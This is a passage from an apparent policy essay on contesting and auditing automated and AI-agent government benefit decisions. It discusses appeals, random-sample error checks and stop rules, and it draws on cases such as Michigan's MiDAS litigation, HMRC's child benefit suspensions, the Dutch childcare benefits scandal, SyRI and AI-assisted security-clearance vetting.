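Gilman calls hearings "vitally important" but argues that they can't deal with the large-scale harm an automated system does, and that they achieve little if neither side can find out how the software reached its result. Court remedies also come years late. A federal judge refused to let the *Cahoo* claimants sue as a class because their experiences differed too much. The last three claimants settled with two of the vendors for a total of $180,000 in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

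Private contractors make this worse, because constitutional duties bind them only if a court treats them as part of the state. The judge in *Cahoo* treated Michigan's vendors that way because they had worked so closely with the state. Gilman points out that a company selling a finished product with little government supervision might escape those duties, even though the risk to claimants is higher. When Indiana paid IBM to run its benefits applications, a clause in the contract stopped claimants from enforcing it.

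Gilman is right about the limits of hearings, and the arithmetic above supports the argument. Those limits justify adding other remedies, but they are a poor reason to cut back on hearings. An audit might reveal that the agent skips second pages, but it wouldn't show that Pruitt had complained to her supervisor twice, or whether the supervisor remembers. A hearing can also get Pruitt her money within weeks, while an audit of the whole system may take a year. An individual case can also lead to systemic change, as when Deanna Amato's challenge to a single debt helped end Robodebt's averaging.

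### AI help for people who appeal

By the formula above, raising the appeal rate could correct more errors than raising the success rate. If every appeal succeeded at the current appeal rate, the agency would still correct only 1,000 of the 10,000 errors. If 40% of people appealed and the success rate stayed the same, it would correct 3,200. AI could raise the appeal rate by explaining the notice, finding the rule and drafting a letter, since few people can pay a lawyer to do these things.

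It would also bring more weak appeals. Suppose the agency had correctly refused another 40,000 people, who appeal at the same rate and lose, and that a referee can decide 1,100 appeals a year:

| | 10% appeal | 40% appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals from people correctly refused | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Wrongful refusals put right | 800 | 3,200 |
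| Referees needed | 5 | 19 |

Either way, the agency holds about six hearings for each error it corrects. If a hearing costs $300, the agency spends about $1,900 to correct a mistake that costs someone like Pruitt $4,000. The extra hearings are worth paying for, but if the agency doesn't hire the referees to hold them, the queue will just get longer. Landau and colleagues call for research into "out-of-control" contestability, such as bots flooding agencies with comments.

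Automated help has gone badly before. In 2015, according to Propel, the tax program TurboTax began faxing food assistance applications to states for its users. Some contained only symbols, and the company soon shut the service down. Propel wants AI agents to act as "assisters", who help prepare a case but don't sign it. It says agents should identify themselves, let users check any fact that affects eligibility, and leave users in control of their accounts. Propel wrote these principles for applications, but checking the facts matters even more in an appeal. If an agent invents a third safety complaint for Pruitt, she could be accused of fraud in a case she should win.

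### May an agent decide an appeal from an agent?

Agencies with 20,000 appeals will want to automate those as well, but two runs of the same model tend to make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the agent refused Pruitt in 18 of 20 runs on her saved file, so an appeal to the same agent with the same file would fail about nine times in ten. A different model might do better, but it would still be missing the second page of a letter if the file contained only the first.

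An agent could reasonably be allowed to grant an appeal at once when the new evidence is clear, such as a dated message to a supervisor about unsafe staffing. That would save the claimant weeks and give the referees more time for other cases. But an agent shouldn't be allowed to reject an appeal. If one agent made the first decision and another rejected the appeal, no official would have considered the case, and someone like Pruitt wouldn't have had the fair hearing that federal law requires.

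The referee can still use AI to organize the file or draft the ruling, as in Nevada, but should hear the claimant before seeing any draft. In Pruitt's case, the referee reads both pages of the letter, asks her why she quit, and rules for her on May 19. The state owes her ten weeks of benefits.

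## Finding and correcting errors across all cases

The referee's ruling gets Joan Pruitt her money but doesn't fix the agent, which still searches for wages by name alone and skips second pages. Other people have lost claims for the same two reasons, and most of them won't appeal.

An agency that finds a fault like this should have a duty to search for everyone the fault affected, reopen their cases without waiting for them to ask, tell them what went wrong, and repair the consequences. M-25-21's seven practices don't include this duty. Governments have mostly corrected such errors under pressure. Australia did so when Robodebt's victims sued, and the Netherlands did so when a scandal forced it to compensate parents it had wrongly accused of benefit fraud.

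### Reopening cases nobody has appealed

Pruitt's state should search its case records for the fault, because it doesn't yet know which results were wrong. The records list every wage search and every page the agent opened, so a query can find each refusal in which the agent searched without a Social Security number or left part of a document unread. Suppose the query returns 2,600 refusals. The state can fix the agent, run all 2,600 files again, and send an adjudicator every file whose result changes, plus a random sample of the rest. Even if staff reviewed all 2,600 by hand at 20 minutes each, a team of 12 would finish in just over two working weeks.

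Most of these people will have missed the 30-day deadline for appeals, so the law has to let the agency reopen a decision that has become final. The search may also turn up people the agent paid by mistake. The state should usually let them keep the money, because they did nothing wrong and because claimants who fear having to repay money won't report faults.

Repairing an error takes more work than reversing the decision, because other offices will have acted on it. In Michigan, for example, the MiDAS software mailed monthly demands, set up payment plans and started taking tax refunds by itself, according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The head of the collections unit testified that she had no power to stop collection. Her staff told people who phoned to dispute a fraud finding to hang up and call customer service, because the agency didn't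 transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. Another unit, which didn't check whether the fraud findings were valid, assembled files so that the attorney general could oppose canceling the debts of people who had gone bankrupt.

The findings also affected people's lives outside the agency. Gilman describes people who struggled to find work because a fraud finding appeared on their background checks. The state also filed criminal charges against 186 people, which it later dropped. An agency that corrects only its own database does not fix these problems. It needs a list of every body that received the decision, and it should send each of them the correction. EU data protection law similarly requires an organization that corrects someone's data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

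Agencies need a duty to look for faults as well as a duty to reopen settled cases when they find one. The duty to reopen begins only when an agency finds a fault, which limits the burden agencies may object to but also gives them a reason not to look. Seventeen months after Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings, the state agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) announced a review of the cases in which staff had some involvement. Congressman Sander Levin had already raised concerns about those cases.

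### Why appeals find faults too late

Suppose an agency issues 1,000 adverse decisions a day, 5% of them are wrong, and an appeal takes 90 days. By the time the first rulings arrive, the agency has made 4,500 wrong decisions. At $4,000 per person, as in the earlier examples, those decisions cost people a total of $18 million.

The first appeal rulings may not alarm anyone either. If one person in ten appeals, about 100 people will appeal the first day's decisions, and only about five of them will have been wrongly refused. If four of those five win, the agency will see four reversals in 100 appeals, and the system will appear to work well.

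Now suppose the agency also picks 60 of each day's adverse decisions at random and has staff examine them again. It should expect to find about three errors a day. The chance that it finds none on the first day is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

So the agency has a 95% chance of knowing about at least one error on the first day instead of the ninetieth. One error doesn't establish a rate, but the estimate improves quickly. After five days the agency has checked 300 decisions and found about 15 errors, which puts the true rate between about 3% and 8%.

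At 20 minutes a file, this takes three reviewers and costs $900 a day, while the wrong decisions cost claimants $200,000 a day. The reviewers should come from outside the team that runs the agent and, like those who check drafts, form their own view first. They should sample decisions the agency has already issued, so that the result includes errors the ordinary human reviewers missed.

The sample has to be random because the people who complain are unusual in having more time, more confidence or a lawyer. Three errors in a random sample of 60 suggest about 50 errors in that day's 1,000 cases, but three successful appeals give no reliable estimate of the total.

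Unemployment agencies already know how to check their decisions for errors. The US Labor Department has each state investigate a random sample of about 450 denied claims a year, a third of which concern why the worker left the job. A state therefore reviews only about three of these cases a week, which is enough to describe its performance over a year but much too few to catch a bad software update.

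Random sampling can be slow to catch rare faults. A fault that ruins one decision in 2,000 would turn up in a daily sample of 60 about once a month. A referee who hears from one determined claimant might well find it first, as Pruitt's did, and the agency can then search its records for other cases. A sample can also include too few people from a small group to reveal problems that affect them. If 30 of the 1,000 people write in Spanish, a random sample of 60 will include about two of them, so the agency should check another ten Spanish-language files each day and report those results separately.

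### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before launch, an agency should write a stop rule that sets how many errors it will accept before the agent stops issuing adverse decisions until someone has found the cause. Without such a rule, an agency with a backlog will find it easy to keep explaining errors away.

Suppose the agency has decided to tolerate an error rate of 2%. It could stop the agent if 6 or more of a day's 60 sampled decisions are wrong, or if 12 or more of a week's 300 are. Here is how often each rule would stop the agent at different true error rates:

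| True error rate | Wrong decisions a day | Chance of a stop on a given day | Chance of a stop in a given week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 20 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 5% | 50 | 8% | 82% |
| 10% | 100 | 56% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 200 | 99% | Over 99% |

The daily rule catches a sudden breakdown, while the weekly one catches a smaller decline. At the tolerated error rate, the weekly rule would stop the agent by mistake about once a year, which seems acceptable. These figures assume that the reviewers find every error in the sample. If they miss some, the agency needs lower thresholds.

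Some errors should stop the agent even if they happen only once. One example is refusing a claim because a name search returned a stranger's wages, since the same search could affect anyone with a common name.

The agency can stop the agent from refusing claims and have staff take over the refusals, while the agent continues to gather evidence and grant claims. This will slow decisions down, so the agency needs enough trained staff to do the work. An official outside the project should have the power to stop the agent, and should have to publish the reason for starting it again.

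A year of good samples is also weak evidence about a new version of the model. After an update, the agency should repeat the test it ran before launch, then let the new version handle perhaps 100 adverse decisions a day while staff check 60 of them. The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size, so checking 60 files out of 100 is about as informative as checking 60 out of 1,000.

The same goes for changes that don't involve the model. New instructions, a new data source, a longer form or less experienced staff can each invalidate earlier test results. Britain's tax authority made several of these changes at once in 2025.

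### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families in the UK. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. It therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against international travel records and identify those who seemed to have left the country for 12 weeks or more. The matching used no AI agent, but an agent could easily make the same mistake with the same records.

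The records were incomplete. They came mainly from details that airlines collect before a flight, so they included people who never boarded. The Home Office had no border data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals wasn't in the system it used to share data. It warned HMRC not to treat a match as proof that someone had moved.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, describes the pilot HMRC ran next, in 2024, on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and dropped anyone who was evidently still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, suspending each family's payments immediately, and judged 61% of the families ineligible. It called the pilot a success and predicted savings of £14 for every £1 spent.

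The other 39% is about 1,400 families. HMRC had assessed that proving eligibility would be a small administrative burden for people like them. A stop rule that counted eligible families who lost payments might have ended the project there, or at least led HMRC to ask for evidence before suspending anyone's payments.

Instead, HMRC began the full program in August 2025 with three changes:

- It moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available, and it thought the check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them.
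- It sent people who had traveled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, in place of a six-page one.
- The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the launch, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before.

Staff agreed on the first two changes at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for the program as a whole. The board that had approved the data sharing had no say over how HMRC ran its enquiries, so HMRC didn't have to tell the board about the changes.

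The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes the case of Sharna Vincent, whose family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to her about the trip two years later. The booking would have been too old to count under the pilot's 12-month search. In Northern Ireland, people who flew out of a local airport and came home through Dublin and across the land border seemed never to have returned.

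By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. Calls from claimants rose, and *The Guardian* and the Belfast news site *The Detail* published families' accounts. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It restored a simpler payroll check, let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, apologized, and gave families four more weeks to reply.

Estimates of the share of families who were eligible have changed over time. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* put it at 63%, but its later *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gave about 13,700 of 23,800, or 58%. The National Audit Office estimated that families were eligible in 59% of the matches that HMRC investigated, with 38% confirmed as ineligible. The 38% may be too high because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible but never saw the letter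 or gave up on its 70 questions.

HMRC met the error-correction duty fairly well at first. It went back to families whose payments it had already suspended, and by mid-November it had automatically restored payments to about 40% of the eligible families. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the eligible families' enquiries, while Michigan took years to do as much.

HMRC did worse at repairing the consequences. It offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, or about £63 each. Fewer than one in 250 of the eligible families whose payments it had suspended received anything. HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation as a good sign, but a family that had just worked through a 14-page letter may not have wanted to fill in another form. HMRC could have paid a small fixed sum to all of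 these families.

The program still saved an estimated £60 million, and the auditors urged HMRC not to give up on using data in new ways. HMRC restarted the program in March 2026 with the payroll check back at the beginning. Families now get a month to reply before they lose any money. HMRC also excluded Northern Irish claimants who had traveled to Ireland, added ferry and rail records, and at first opened only 50 new cases a week. If it had started at that pace in August 2025, the program would have affected a few hundred families by the end of October instead of nearly 24,000.

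### Who gets to check, and what they can see

The National Audit Office could question HMRC's staff and read its internal review, so it could establish who had dropped the payroll check and why. Claimants and reporters could not learn this from outside. Even with this access, the auditors could not find out how long HMRC took on average to restore a family's payments, or what proportion of enquiries involved the longer letter, because HMRC had never measured either.

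An official watchdog also depends on honest answers. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, while the scheme was still running, and recommended clearer letters and more help for people who disputed a debt. The investigation didn't resolve whether income averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. Auditors and ombudsmen should therefore be able to demand the legal advice behind a system as well as its data.

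Agencies can audit themselves, and they have the best data for it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. In February 2024 the department analyzed the model's fairness and found statistically significant differences between groups, including by age, disability and nationality, in how often the model wrongly flagged people. It didn't examine race or sex. The public learned of this in December 2024, when campaigners obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The version they received concealed which age groups and nationalities had fared worse, because officials feared that fraudsters would exploit the information.

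The department concluded that there was no immediate concern about discrimination because a member of staff makes the final decision. But the department was assessing its own work, and people in the affected groups couldn't check its reasoning. Having a person make the final decision also doesn't remove a difference in who gets investigated.

Outsiders can find errors in a government model if they have the right data, as journalists did in Sweden. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate for fraud in a benefit for people who stay home with a sick child. The agency refused to explain the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, but they obtained data on about 6,000 investigated people from a separate government inspectorate. Some of those people had been chosen at random, which gave the journalists a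 baseline for comparison. In 2024 they reported that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others.

The journalists could measure the pattern without seeing the model, but they couldn't explain which part of the model was responsible. Their data was also from 2017, so the agency could reply that things had changed. An agency that takes a daily random sample would have up-to-date figures of this kind and could release them with names and identifying details removed.

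In Spain, government software called BOSCO checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a transparency group, found that it was denying the discount to some people who were entitled to it, and in 2018 asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two courts upheld the refusal. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio. It held that the public has a strong interest in seeing how software determines people's rights, and that neither objection justified keeping the code secret.

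For a rules program like BOSCO, the code contains the rules, so a lawyer and a programmer can compare it with the law line by line. But Civio could read the code that runs an AI agent and still learn little about why the agent refuses widows or large families. An outside auditor of an agent needs its instructions, the records of a random sample of cases, and permission to submit invented files and see the resulting decisions. A Spanish-style right of access would have to cover all three to be as useful as it is for BOSCO.

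### Suing the state: *Bauserman*

When an agency doesn't correct its errors, the people it harmed can sue, but two lawsuits over MiDAS show that suing can leave much of the harm unrepaired.

Grant Bauserman sued Michigan's unemployment agency in September 2015, three months after it took his tax refund. Teddy Broe, who joined the suit, had missed the agency's notices because it posted them to an online account he no longer used. The agency charged him more than $8,000 and took his refunds. It reversed its findings against both men that autumn and returned the money, but they argued that it had violated their right to due process under the state constitution and owed them damages.

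Bauserman and Broe took seven years to establish that they could sue. State law gave them six months to file, and in 2017 an appeals court dismissed the case because it counted the six months from the fraud notices. Two years later the state's highest court ruled that the period began only when the agency took their money. Under that ruling Bauserman and Broe had filed in time, but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had still filed too late.

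Michigan had no statute allowing damages for this kind of violation, but in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four justices of the Michigan Supreme Court held that none was needed. They reasoned that a right has little force without a remedy, so courts may award damages for a constitutional violation unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. The justices considered the ordinary appeals process inadequate because the plaintiffs were challenging the use of a system that took people's property without a fair hearing, rather than disputing a benefits decision.

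Three justices dissented. Justice David Viviano argued that courts can order the government to stop violating the constitution, but only the legislature can decide that it must pay for past violations. This is a serious argument, but an order to stop would have done little for Bauserman, since the agency had switched off the automatic findings before he sued.

The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The lawyers received 9,989 submissions through a website for people who thought they might qualify, but only about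 3,200 people did, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*.

The lawyer for those 3,200 people told Bridge Michigan, in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, that they would all recover more than they had lost. The average payment is $6,250 before legal fees. But the settlement excluded people from whom the state had first taken money before a cutoff date (Michigan Public, 2022), probably because of the six-month deadline. Someone whose wages the state took in 2014 could have been harmed as much as Bauserman and received nothing from the settlement.

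In 2023, the lawyers and the agency drew up a list of everyone eligible and what each had lost. The agency could presumably have done most of this in 2015 without a lawsuit.

A settlement doesn't guarantee better behavior. Five years after the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised not to collect repayments during appeals, another group sued, alleging that it had made them repay benefits before their appeals were over. That case settled for $55 million.

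### Suing officials and vendors: *Cahoo*

In 2017, Patti Jo Cahoo and others instead sued 19 agency staff and three contractors in federal court. This let them rely on the US Constitution and pursue the companies that had helped build MiDAS, but every part of the strategy ran into problems.

Officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit refused to grant it because the claimants alleged conduct that *Goldberg* plainly forbids. But evidence later showed that the state had taken the remaining claimants' money only long after accusing them. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that no earlier case clearly covered that situation and granted the last two officials immunity.

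The same judges wrote that it "does not make sense to empower a computer program to make fraud findings", but they treated this as bad policy, not as proof that the officials had violated a clearly established right. Qualified immunity works especially badly with new technology. When an agency first uses an agent in some new way, there will seldom be an earlier case that clearly forbids it. If courts keep dismissing lawsuits for that reason, there still won't be one when the next agency does the same.

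After the trial judge refused to let the claimants sue as a class, any victory would have covered only them. A month later Suzette Heathcote, whom the agency had also accused of fraud, tried to take over the class claims. The courts ruled that she was too late, nearly four years into the lawsuit. Yet while the class claims were pending, she had good reason to think the original claimants were representing her.

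The trial judge was not persuaded by the companies' argument that they had only done what the state asked. CSG had helped to write the state's request for bids, which called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". Fast Enterprises had built the system and agreed to share responsibility for making sure it was lawful. The judge ruled that a jury could find that both companies had helped to cause the harm, because wrong fraud findings were a foreseeable result of their work. He also rejected Fast's defense that it had followed instructions in good faith, because Michigan law required the agency to have designated representatives, not software, examine claims.

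No jury considered this. SAS, the third company, was already out of the case because the court lacked jurisdiction over it. Three claimants had been through bankruptcy, and the remaining companies argued that any right to sue now belonged to those claimants' creditors, but the judge let their claims continue for the time being. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that the claimants settled and dropped the case in January 2024. CSG paid $120,000 and Fast paid $60,000. A vendor deciding how carefully to test its next product could treat such payments as a minor expense on a $47 million system.

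The trial judge's reasoning isn't binding precedent, but it should worry companies that sell AI agents to government, especially those that promise legal compliance or advise an agency to remove its staff from the process.

Agencies can fix much of this in their contracts. A contract can require the vendor to help trace everyone a fault affected, rerun their cases without charge, and pay for wrongful refusals that its product caused. It can also give claimants the right to enforce these terms. States already use contracts to protect their own money. Indiana won $78 million from IBM over a failed benefits system, under the same contract that claimants couldn't enforce.

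## Judging whether a person can be trusted

Joan Pruitt won because her case depended on a fact, and page two of her employer's letter, which was in her file, proved it. If the agent had instead reported that she was 70% likely to lie to the agency, neither that page nor anything else she could send would have rebutted that estimate.

Decisions about whether a person can be trusted are hard to get right and even harder to contest, partly because the standard is so open-ended. US officials can grant a security clearance only if they find that doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and under their guidelines they must resolve any doubt against the applicant. Almost anything about a person can raise a doubt. Spying is also rare, so most suspicions of it are wrong, and agencies seldom find out which ones. When an agency refuses someone a clearance, nobody learns whether that person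 would have sold secrets, so the refusal never counts as a mistake. Applicants can use documents to dispute claims about their past, but not to prove how they will behave in the future.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays benefits that cover between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, depending on income. In 2013 a broadcaster revealed that a gang had been helping Bulgarian migrants claim rent and health allowances and leave the country before anyone checked their claims. About 800 people had received some €4 million this way. Parliament demanded tougher controls, and the tax authority set up a team to look for childcare businesses that helped parents cheat.

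One of the team's targets was Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. A judge had found no fraud there in 2012, and officials who visited sixteen of its childminders in 2013 found none either. In April 2014 the tax authority classified 317 of Dadim's clients, almost all of them dual citizens, as fraudsters anyway.

In many such cases the team assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of a business's clients were fraudulent. One estimate is that about 2,200 families suffered as a result. Officials referred only 200 people to prosecutors, who obtained 15 convictions and eight settlements, or about one conviction or settlement for every hundred families. Convictions undercount fraud, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 1% and 80%.

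The repayment rule made an accusation ruinous. For example, a family whose childcare cost €12,000 a year and who qualified for 90% of it would receive €10,800 and owe the childminder the other €1,200. If they paid only €900, their real costs would be €11,700 and they would be entitled to €10,530, so they would have received €270 too much. The tax authority would demand the whole €10,800. About 8,000 parents lost their benefits over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unreported change in income. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the rule until October 2019, when it decided that the tax authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate.

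Officials could also label a parent's conduct "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Parents with this label couldn't get the arrangement available to other debtors, who paid what they could for two years, after which the authority treated the rest as uncollectable. An internal memo from 2016 recommended giving the label to anyone who owed more than €3,000, although the government couldn't say whether staff had followed it. The size of a debt is no evidence of intent, especially when the rule turns a €270 mistake into a debt of €10,800.

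The tax authority also used a model to score applications for risk, and staff checked the riskiest ones. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International later reported that staff weren't told why a case had been selected. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator called the benefits department's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, though it did not find ethnic profiling.

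By the usual estimate, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensating the Dadim parents, and one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised it to stop fighting parents in court. In 2019 the cabinet rejected a plan to compensate the Dadim parents early, partly because it feared setting a precedent. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticized parliament and the Council of State. The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, whatever their losses, and resigned on January 15, 2021. It planned to pay within four months, but the payments took years.

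### What the software caused and what officials caused

This scandal was only partly about an algorithm. The risk model influenced whom the authority checked, and its use of nationality exposed foreigners to more checks. But Dadim came under suspicion because of reports to the local government. Officials invented the 80–20 assumption and the label. Parliament passed the benefits law without a hardship clause, and judges approved the harsh reading of it.

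If the tax authority had never used the model, Dadim's clients would still have lost everything. If it had kept the model but claimed back only what people had been overpaid, the flagged families would have faced an unfair amount of paperwork and sometimes a modest bill. The discrimination would still have been wrong, but it would have ruined far fewer people. An agency that plans to use an agent for fraud detection should therefore review its penalties before the model.

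### SyRI and the secret risk model

In February 2020, while the childcare scandal was still unfolding, the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind another Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI let public bodies combine their data on people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, and use a risk model to pick out people to investigate for fraud. The government kept the model and its indicators secret because it thought people would otherwise change their behavior to avoid detection. It had no duty to tell people that it had flagged them.

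The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but held that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A law that intrudes on private life must strike a fair balance, and nobody outside the government, including the judges, could check how SyRI reached its results or which facts were supposed to indicate fraud. The government had also used SyRI only in poor neighborhoods. The court worried that the model might be linking fraud to low income or a migrant background, and the secrecy made it impossible to rule this out. The government didn't appeal.

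Civil society groups brought the case against SyRI and didn't have to find anyone it had wrongly flagged, which is important because people can't challenge a suspicion they don't know about. The judgment means that a government can't defend a risk model by asking a court to trust it. It doesn't forbid every secret model, since it depended on how much data SyRI used and how few safeguards the law contained.

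### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Secrecy would matter less if the judgments were reliable. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) contains the best-known demonstration that they can't be, at least when the aim is to find spies. It describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. The test scores 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is better than the council thought a real polygraph could do. The agency can adjust the test to flag more people or fewer.

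| | Suspicious setting | Lenient setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |

With the suspicious setting, 1,606 people fail, of whom 1,598 are loyal, while the lenient setting lets most of the spies keep their jobs. The cause is the low base rate of spies, as with fraud in the earlier example.

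Even a much more accurate tool would flag far more loyal employees than spies. Suppose an AI tool also caught eight of the ten spies but wrongly flagged only 1% of loyal employees, instead of the polygraph's 16%. It would flag about 100 loyal people along with the eight spies. For half of the people it flags to be spies, it could wrongly flag only about one loyal employee in 1,250.

Screening questions are also vague. A person who is asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person may not know whether a remark to their spouse counts. The council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. An AI tool trained on examiners' past verdicts would learn from judgments based on vague questions and unclear or unstable criteria.

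The council accepted that polygraphs may deter some spies and prompt some confessions. It recommended that agencies treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors can follow a screening test with a better one, but there is no better test for loyalty. Congress told the Energy Department to revamp its polygraph program in light of the council's report. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) later set out options ranging from expanding the program to ending polygraph screening of applicants and employees.

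### Can AI improve the polygraph?

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that vets people for clearances, has been trying to modernize the polygraph. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When asked about critics' objections, DCSA replied that its current polygraph research uses no generative AI, language models, facial analysis or vocal analysis, though it will keep following those technologies. It didn't mention another project in its slides, to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in what people say and write, so it is unclear whether the agency has distanced itself from that work too.

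The critics have good evidence against using voices to detect deception. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed technologies for detecting deception from a distance and found most unproven and none mature. It called voice stress analysis "useless", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2021).

DCSA has also studied EyeDetect, a commercial system that turns eye movements and changes in pupil size into a credibility score. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* reports that tests at the Defense Intelligence Agency had mixed results, but the government then commissioned its own algorithm. DCSA said that Congress required it to evaluate such systems and that it would give the results to decision makers. Studying the technology is reasonable, but using it to refuse a clearance would be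 harder to justify. Biometric Update found nothing in the clearance directives that allows officials to treat eye movements as evidence.

Supporters and critics disagree about what a physical reaction means. In The Intercept (2023), the researcher Meijer argued that strong emotion might mean someone is lying or is afraid of not being believed. A defender of the technology replied that critics misunderstand correlation, because without one nobody could tell liars from truthful people at all. A correlation does exist, but one strong enough to help with two suspects in a burglary can be useless for finding ten spies among 10,000 people. AI might measure the fear more precisely, but the agency still wouldn't know what caused it. The National Research Council also cited evidence that truthful people from stigmatized groups may react the way examiners expect liars to.

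Agencies sometimes treat a bad polygraph reading as more than a lead. A commentary in Defense One (2025) describes agencies halting clearances after examiners noticed strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even though nobody documented any disqualifying behavior. Michigan Public reported that the FBI, the Pentagon and Homeland Security turned to polygraphs in 2025 to look for people who leak to the press. Polygraphs are better suited to asking about one particular leak than to general screening. But if an agency tests an office of 200 people to find a single leaker, a person who fails is still most likely innocent.

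### Watching people who already have clearances

Most vetting relies on records rather than physical reactions. DCSA carries out about 95% of the federal government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). It used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years but, with a few exceptions, stopped at the end of June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which software regularly checks criminal, financial and other records and alerts staff to anything of concern.

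Officials have a strong argument for this. According to Biometric Update, one said DCSA now learns of possible problems seven years and one month sooner for people with secret clearances, and two years and seven months sooner for those with top secret clearances. If police arrest someone on a Friday, an analyst sees it on Monday. An arrest is also a fact the person can check and explain. Someone sinking into debt may be better off if the agency asks about it early, before a foreign government offers to help.

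The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes eVetting, a service that automates decisions in simpler cases and gets people to work weeks faster. But the council also found that DCSA's caseload had grown, partly because staff had to follow up on alerts, and it rated progress on managing risk as "poor". GAO examined 305 statistics that the government used to oversee clearances and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the 191 concerned simple measures, such as how long a case took. Agencies will find it much harder to count how many loyal people their software wrongly flags.

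Mark Nehmer, who leads analytics and innovation at DCSA, said in June 2026 that AI could cut parts of the process from "months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. He expects about 43,000 clearance requests a year as the Pentagon buys more from commercial companies. The AI would make "little tiny decisions" and hand a package of evidence to a human analyst, who would draw the conclusion. Nehmer didn't specify which AI systems the agency would use.

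### Screening researchers and grant applicants

Similar checks now apply to people without security clearances. The Pentagon had two staff to oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards, and its inspector general found that nobody was thoroughly checking researchers' disclosures of foreign money and jobs. Navy Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon responded in January 2026 by ordering a search for tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring". *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department also uses AI to look for research grant applicants' links to potential adversaries.

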